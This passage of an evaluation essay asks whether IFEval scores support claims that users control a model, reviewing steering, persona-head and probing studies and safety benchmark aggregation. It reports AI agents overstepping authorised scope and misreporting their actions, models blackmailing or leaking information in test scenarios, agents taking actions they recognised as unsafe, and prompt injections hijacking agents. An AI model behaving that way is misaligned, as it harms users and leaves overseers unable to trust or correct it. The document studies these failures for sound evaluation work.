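The same doubt applies to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, in which Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal difference between values a model expresses by default and values it expresses because it is prompted to. For each of ten values from a psychological theory, such as security and tradition, they calculated two steering vectors, one from responses given under a system prompt to prioritise the value and one from responses given without such a prompt.

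When Han and colleagues added the prompted vector to Qwen2.5-7B, scores on a values questionnaire rose by an average of 2.21 points on a six-point scale. After they removed its overlap with the unprompted vector, adding it still raised scores by 1.62 points. Prompting therefore seems to add something beyond the value itself. The difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors also pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Han and colleagues averaged these differences and proposed that the result represents compliance with instructions in general.

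If they are right, adding this direction should help a model on IFEval. The figures below are the share of IFEval constraints passed.

| Model | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.304 |

Accuracy halved in Llama and fell by more than half in the smallest model, while Qwen2.5-7B gained a little. On a translation task, where the instruction was to refer to someone as a man or a woman, applying the direction at strength 8 raised Llama's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.52. Han and colleagues conclude that the direction can bring out abilities a model already has but can't create new ones. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why Llama's accuracy halved.

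Damage to the text is a plausible cause of the drop. The researchers set the steering strength for Qwen2.5-7B partly by checking that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than 5 points, but a model can pick the right option and still write badly. Before steering, Llama passed only 30% of the constraints here, compared with 79% in Sorensen and colleagues' test of the same model, so the two set-ups must differ considerably. The detailed evidence that prompted vectors strengthen values comes from Qwen2.5-7B, the one model whose IFEval score did not fall. The drop in Llama's score is therefore poor evidence that steering and instruction following use different mechanisms.

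Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, checked for this kind of damage by steering two models toward and away from six personas, including a humorous one and a sycophantic one. GPT-4.1 mini scored every response for the persona and for coherence. Strong steering made the text incoherent but barely changed MMLU scores. IFEval scores declined only modestly, and later than coherence did. A stable IFEval score therefore doesn't prove that a model still writes coherently.

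Izawa and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce a persona. Each layer of a language model contains a few dozen attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads in layer 20 contributed strongly to all six personas. While a system prompt still told the model to adopt a persona, the researchers switched off the heads that contributed most in that layer, then in layer 15. The personas became much weaker, but switching off random heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable when the persona heads were switched off, and IFEval scores did not drop.

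This is the cleanest result of the group because it includes a coherence check, which the others lack, and the model passes it. Izawa and colleagues infer that style and instruction following rely on separate machinery. But the persona came from a system prompt, so the altered model was disobeying an instruction. The experiment shows that a model can lose the ability to obey "be humorous" but still obey "use no commas". Someone who counts both as instruction following can accept that result and reply that IFEval tests only one of the skills involved.

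When the researchers used these heads to amplify harmful personas, IFEval scores sometimes fell more than when they steered a whole layer's output, a cruder method. This suggests some overlap between the two abilities. The researchers did not test the reverse by looking for heads that matter for IFEval but not for personas. In two larger models, similar heads appeared in several layers, so removing a persona cleanly may be harder in bigger models.

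### One mechanism or many skills

The reply about IFEval depends on the assumption that instruction following is a bundle of skills. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested that idea on three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of instruction: character count, word count, JSON format, a word to include, a word to avoid, topic, sentiment, toxicity and register (formal or informal). For each kind, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a response meets the instruction. They also trained general probes on all nine kinds together.

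If a model checked all instructions with a single mechanism, a general probe should do about as well as specialist probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the specialists averaged 76% and the general probes 72%, where guessing gets 50%. The gap was 7 points in Gemma 2 2B and 8 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. These modest gaps would be weak evidence against a single mechanism on their own. Rocchetti and Ferrara put more weight on a second test, in which they deleted from the activations whatever one probe relied on and found that most of the other probes did not get worse. Deleting what the general probe used also had little effect on most specialists, which suggests that those specialists did not rely on whatever the nine kinds of instruction have in common.

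They conclude that models coordinate many separate skills. Their results also bear on the distinction between the two constructs. Counting words and formatting JSON look like IFEval tasks, while sentiment and register look more like steering. If a model had one internal ability for instruction following and another for steerability, its representations of the first two tasks should be more similar to each other than to those of the second two. When the researchers grouped the nine instructions by the similarity of their internal representations, only the smallest model kept counting and formatting apart from sentiment and register. In Gemma, all four fell in the same group, and in Llama, sentiment was grouped with word count and register with JSON.

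However, the probes may reveal little about how models follow instructions. Each model read a fixed set of responses, many of them from other models or existing texts, and the probes detected whether those responses met the instruction. A model could recognise formal text without being able to write formally on request. The deletions changed the probes' accuracy, but the study did not test whether they also changed what the models wrote. The study is therefore better evidence that models represent these properties separately than that they use separate skills to follow instructions.

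### Which of the four answers survives

Two results are hard to reconcile with the broadest version of the claim that instruction following and steerability are a single construct. A model can gain 50 points on IFEval without becoming any more accurate when steered by example, and switching off a few attention heads can weaken a persona without lowering the IFEval score. Differences in difficulty or sensitivity between tests could account for either result alone, but they would have to work differently in each case.

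Pretrained models steer well by example but follow instructions badly, which few or no models should do if steerability includes instruction following. Conversely, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that in-context steerability can be seen as a subset of instruction-following tasks. This view holds only if "instruction following" covers far more than IFEval measures, because the models that improved so much on IFEval did not improve at in-context steerability.

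There is also little support for treating instruction following and steerability as completely separate. Strengthening the system prompt improved both scores at first, and steering toward harmful personas disturbed both. These experiments best fit two overlapping constructs, but if Rocchetti and Ferrara are right, there may be a dozen smaller skills with no natural way to divide them between the two labels.

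The evidence for that conclusion comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller and all well behind the current frontier. Developers may since have trained newer models to handle both kinds of task. The evidence also mainly covers steering by example and by persona. No experiment has yet changed one score and measured the other when a user steers by typing a request to change a text, as in Chang and colleagues' test, so instruction following and steerability could still be a single construct in that case.

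## What follows for safety claims that rest on one score

If instruction following and steerability overlap without being identical, a score above 90 on IFEval is not enough to support a developer's argument that a model is safe to deploy because its users can control it. How much more support the argument needs depends on what "control" includes and how closely the two traits are related.

### The missing warrant

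Michael Kane's argument-based view of validity is useful for examining the developer's reasoning. On this view, no test is valid in the abstract, and anyone who uses a score has to justify their particular interpretation of it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) breaks such a justification into three parts: the data, the claim, and the warrant, which is the assumption that connects them.

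Using a model's answers to IFEval's 541 prompts to claim that users can control it assumes, without stating it, that whatever makes a model keep to word limits and avoid commas also makes it do what its users want in general. That is a strong assumption, because control includes being able to change one thing without side effects, keep the model within the task it was given, and stop it, none of which IFEval tests. Control also requires the model to ignore instructions from people who have no right to give them, which IFEval doesn't test either.

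A model that follows instructions readily may even be worse at ignoring instructions from people other than its user. Many models now work as agents, which use tools such as a browser or an email account, and an attacker can hide a command in a web page that the agent reads. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the InjecAgent benchmark to measure how well 18 models resisted these attacks, called prompt injections. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1 on IFEval but had the lowest resistance of the 18, with attacks succeeding in 69% of its valid outputs. A model can therefore be very good at following instructions and still be easy for someone other than its user to control.

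Telling an agent to behave safely also seems to have a limited effect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety measures in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10% on four benchmarks. On several benchmarks, agents also took actions they had recognised as unsafe, so a failure to understand the risk can't fully explain the unsafe behaviour.

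A narrower claim would need a weaker assumption. For example, to conclude that a model will usually keep to a word limit, a developer only has to assume that users' requests resemble IFEval's prompts.

### How safety documents use these scores

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 models for risks such as cyberattacks and self-replication, and reports IFEval scores for all of them. The scores range from 73.0 for Qwen2.5 7B to 92.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From these scores, the lab infers only that a model can follow explicit, checkable instructions. IFEval is also one of 11 general benchmarks, including tests of coding and mathematics, that the lab averages into a capability score.

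In its analysis of cyberattacks, the lab lists instruction following among the general capabilities a model needs to carry out an attack. It does not treat IFEval as evidence of control. A higher IFEval score therefore counts towards a model's potential for harm, although the developer in the opening example would cite the same score as reassurance.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of agents that operate a computer over long tasks, comes closer to supporting the developer's argument. It finds that models with stronger instruction following generally behave more safely. But it concludes that capability gives only partial protection, since some models still acted on unverified assumptions or complied with malicious users. The safety rate also excludes tasks the agent failed to complete. The correlation doesn't show that better instruction following made the agents safer, because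 the trend was clearest among proprietary models, and the paper suggests safety training as one likely reason.

Seven of the Shanghai lab's models also appear in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, though perhaps in slightly different versions. Across those seven, IFEval's rank correlation is exactly 0 with resistance to prompt injection and −0.39 with safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Seven models are too few to rely on. Wang and colleagues found that two of their own safety measures correlated at −0.64 across the first seven models but at 0.02 across 18.

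The developer's unqualified inference appears in neither safety document, but a reader could easily draw it from Meta's table of results, which lists IFEval under the heading "Steerability".

### How often the inference would fail

The correlation between the two traits determines how often a model that follows instructions well would be hard to steer. Suppose that both traits follow a bivariate normal distribution across models, so that each has a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter. Let both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Among models exactly one standard deviation above average in instruction following, steerability then has a mean of ρ and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The share of these models with below-average steerability is

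Φ(−ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a correlation of 0.6, this is Φ(−0.6/0.8), or Φ(−0.75), which is about 23%.

| Correlation | Below average in steerability | Less than one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 59% |

If instruction following and steerability correlate at 0.9, a model that follows instructions well is very unlikely to be below average in steerability. But 59% of such models stand out less in steerability than in instruction following. The developer can therefore more safely argue that the model is not unusually hard to steer than that it is unusually easy to steer.

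If the two traits correlate at 0.85, the failure rate is about 5%, or one model in 20. That correlation is also one of the usual cut-offs for treating two constructs as distinct, so keeping the failure rate that low requires traits that are almost indistinguishable by that standard.

In practice, the failure rate would be higher than in the table because an evaluator sees a score that measures the trait imperfectly. If the traits correlate at 0.6 and the instruction-following test has a reliability of 0.8, the score correlates with steerability at 0.6 × √0.8, or 0.54, and the failure rate rises from 23% to 26%. It rises further when the evaluator is choosing among models of similar size. In the earlier invented example, adjusting for size reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.38, which would make the failure rate 34%.

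These are illustrations, because nobody has a good estimate of the real correlation. In the comparison of five models, the correlation between IFEval and steering ranged from −0.80 to 0.97 depending on the steering test. The assumption that scores are normally distributed also fails when most scores are near the maximum, as IFEval scores now are for leading models. A below-average model is not necessarily unsafe, since an average model might be perfectly controllable or not controllable at all.

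### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety score can also rise just because a model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was among chat models of the time. They measured each model's capability by its score on the first principal component of 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which is closely related to the general factor. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behaviour, and correlated the results with the capability scores.

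| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a model judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that human voters prefer | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

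The capability component explained about 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks it was derived from, so a typical capability benchmark correlated with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with it about as strongly. Ren and colleagues class MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as alignment tests, and they say alignment evaluations measure "helpfulness or instruction-following". They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

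This finding weakens some claims more than others. If a developer says its safety research raised a TruthfulQA score, greater general capability could also explain the increase. The cause doesn't matter if the developer claims only that the new model repeats fewer misconceptions than the old one.

The scoring rule can change the result even when the data stay the same. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on MMLU questions. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure that directly compares confidence with accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a leaderboard that used it to compare models' calibration would mostly rank them by accuracy.

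Later studies have found a less uniform relation between capability and safety. Wang and colleagues combined two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, into one score. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four, with increases of 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT. More capable models are safer on some tests and less safe on others, so an average over safety tests is hard to interpret.

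### Models with the same average and different failings

In Wang and colleagues' results, the two models below, both from 2024, have almost the same average score on two safety tests. Scores on both tests range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Resisting injected commands (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.605 |
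| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.600 |

GPT-4o mini looks like the better choice for an assistant that reads untrusted web pages on behalf of a trusted employee, while Llama 3.1 8B looks better for a public service whose users may be criminals. But Llama's high AgentHarm score may have little to do with caution. The score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, not on whether it refuses, so a small model can look safe because it is bad at using tools.

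Two audits from 2026 tested whether this problem is general. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. The comparative fit index was above the usual threshold with three factors (0.97) but below it with two (0.88).

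The factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard.

An unweighted average of these benchmarks would reward excessive refusal. Five of the eight give credit for refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is described as a test of over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the five and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, averaging 83% over those six.

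The names of the other two factors are less convincing, because the factors also match the way the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. The two in the "contextual harm" factor are the only ones scored by string matching, and one of them, AdvBench, consists of direct harmful requests. The "truthfulness" factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another refusal test, and both were graded by other kinds of automatic scorer. Differences in scoring method could therefore explain part of this grouping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise the loadings and are not validated constructs, and that their data don't clearly favour either two or three factors.

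The second audit avoids this problem because the same two language models judged every answer. Stewart and colleagues asked whether refusing harmful requests is a single attribute. They started with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, but nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of them, so they analysed only the fourth, HarmBench, using 398 items and 81 models. The items are of three kinds: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

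Like Desai and colleagues, they predicted a hidden fifth of the results, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of item. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the measure Sorensen and colleagues used for steering, where lower is better. The best version with one ability scored 0.322, compared with 0.258 for three, which means the predictions typically gave the actual results probabilities of 72% and 77%. Using HarmBench's seven subject areas instead of the three kinds of item gave almost the same log-loss, 0.255.

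Copyright requests account for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorised the lyric, which is unrelated to judging a request harmful. When the researchers removed the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Direct and embedded requests are still not quite interchangeable. Their abilities correlate at 0.785, so if abilities are normally distributed, about 10% of models that are one standard deviation above average at refusing direct requests would be below average at refusing embedded ones. For copyright requests, where the correlation is 0.451, the share would be about 31%.

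The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, the developer still made a difference on 13 items. When models were given a separate ability estimate for each kind of item, that number fell to one. This comparison is rougher than the log-loss result because it includes only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and because the ability estimates partly absorb real differences between developers.

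OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a specific failing can matter more than an average. The company scrapped the model's planned October release after internal testing raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

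An agent that exceeds its authorised scope may still complete its task, so it would pass a test that checks only the task. A side effect in a rewritten text can be missed in the same way. If the agent also reports its actions inaccurately, the user may never find out. An average could easily hide such a failing. If a new model gained 2 points on each of nine tests and lost 15 on the tenth, its average would still rise by 0.3.

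### In defence of a single score

Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. A company narrowing 50 candidate models to five could reasonably start with an average, but that average would be weak evidence that any one of the five resists prompt injection. Even the ranking depends on which benchmarks are averaged, since Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between their safety benchmarks.

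Others might defend composite scores by arguing that "safety", like steering error or the Apgar score, is meant to combine separate things, so its parts need not correlate. But whoever chooses the weights is then judging what matters, and should defend that judgement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this point about refusal and over-refusal.

Equal weights are also a choice, and they can have unintended effects. The Shanghai lab rescales each benchmark so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. On this scale, GPT-4o's IFEval score of 79.3 becomes 0.33. If the lab had included a very weak model with a score of 20, the same 79.3 would have become 0.82.

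A composite score can be the lowest of its component scores instead of their mean. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 8B would score 0.32 and GPT-4o mini 0.31. Readers would know that both models have a serious weakness, but not what it is. The lowest score is also more sensitive than the mean to random error in a single test.

The most practical objection to separate scores is that they require more testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues largely answer it for safety benchmarks. They built a 25-item test for each of the three factors, using less than 2% of the full set in total. For models not used to choose the items, the short tests produced rankings much like those from the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of 25 items did nearly as well for refusal strictness (0.90) and contextual harm (0.87), but much worse for truthfulness (0.67).

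For several individual benchmarks, about ten items were enough when a program chose each one based on the model's previous answers. This reduced the cost by 97% to 99%. But a short test has all the faults of the long one, and the best items may stop being informative as models improve. Nobody appears to have built such tests for steerability, where each item may require a long rewrite. Even there, using fewer items would be a better way to save money than not measuring side effects.

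### What to report instead

An evaluator should start with the safety claim and report evidence for each thing it depends on. For a claim about control, that means separate results for following explicit constraints, reaching a target, avoiding side effects, staying within the authorised task and resisting commands from outsiders. If two of these results rank a large and varied set of models the same way, the evaluator can combine them and report the correlation that justifies this. Ren and colleagues also recommend reporting each safety benchmark's correlation with general capability.

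Each score should come with its scoring rule and test conditions. Meta reports an IFEval score of 92.1 for Llama 3.3 70B and the Shanghai lab reports 88.5, a large difference when leading models are only a few points apart. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the exact model version, system prompt, settings and judge.

Evaluators should also report what a trivial strategy would score. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. The main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If π is the share of unsafe records, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.69 here. Wang and colleagues found that this score beat five of the 21 models tested, all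 of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same strategy 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Pass rates alone are a weak guide to risk. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of passes or failures. They suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a rate about seven times as high. In a large collection of real conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. The expected failures are therefore about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower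 figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) This calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many involving sexual content. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

Finally, the report should state what nobody tested. Only 34% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they leave out. For Llama 3.3 70B, a fuller report on control might look like this:

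| Part of the claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Follows explicit constraints | 92.1 on IFEval, where a meaningless fixed answer gets about 18 |
| Does so consistently | Passes all ten versions of a prompt 71% of the time |
| Reaches a requested target | Median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing at random |
| Avoids side effects | Median orthogonality of 0.718, where 0 means no side effects |
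| Resists outsiders' commands | 0.31 on InjecAgent, the lowest of 18 models |
| Stops when told to | Not tested |

These results would support a developer's claim that the model usually satisfies constraints a program can check, but not a claim that users control it. They would also give the developer good reason not to let the model read untrusted web pages while it has access to someone's email.
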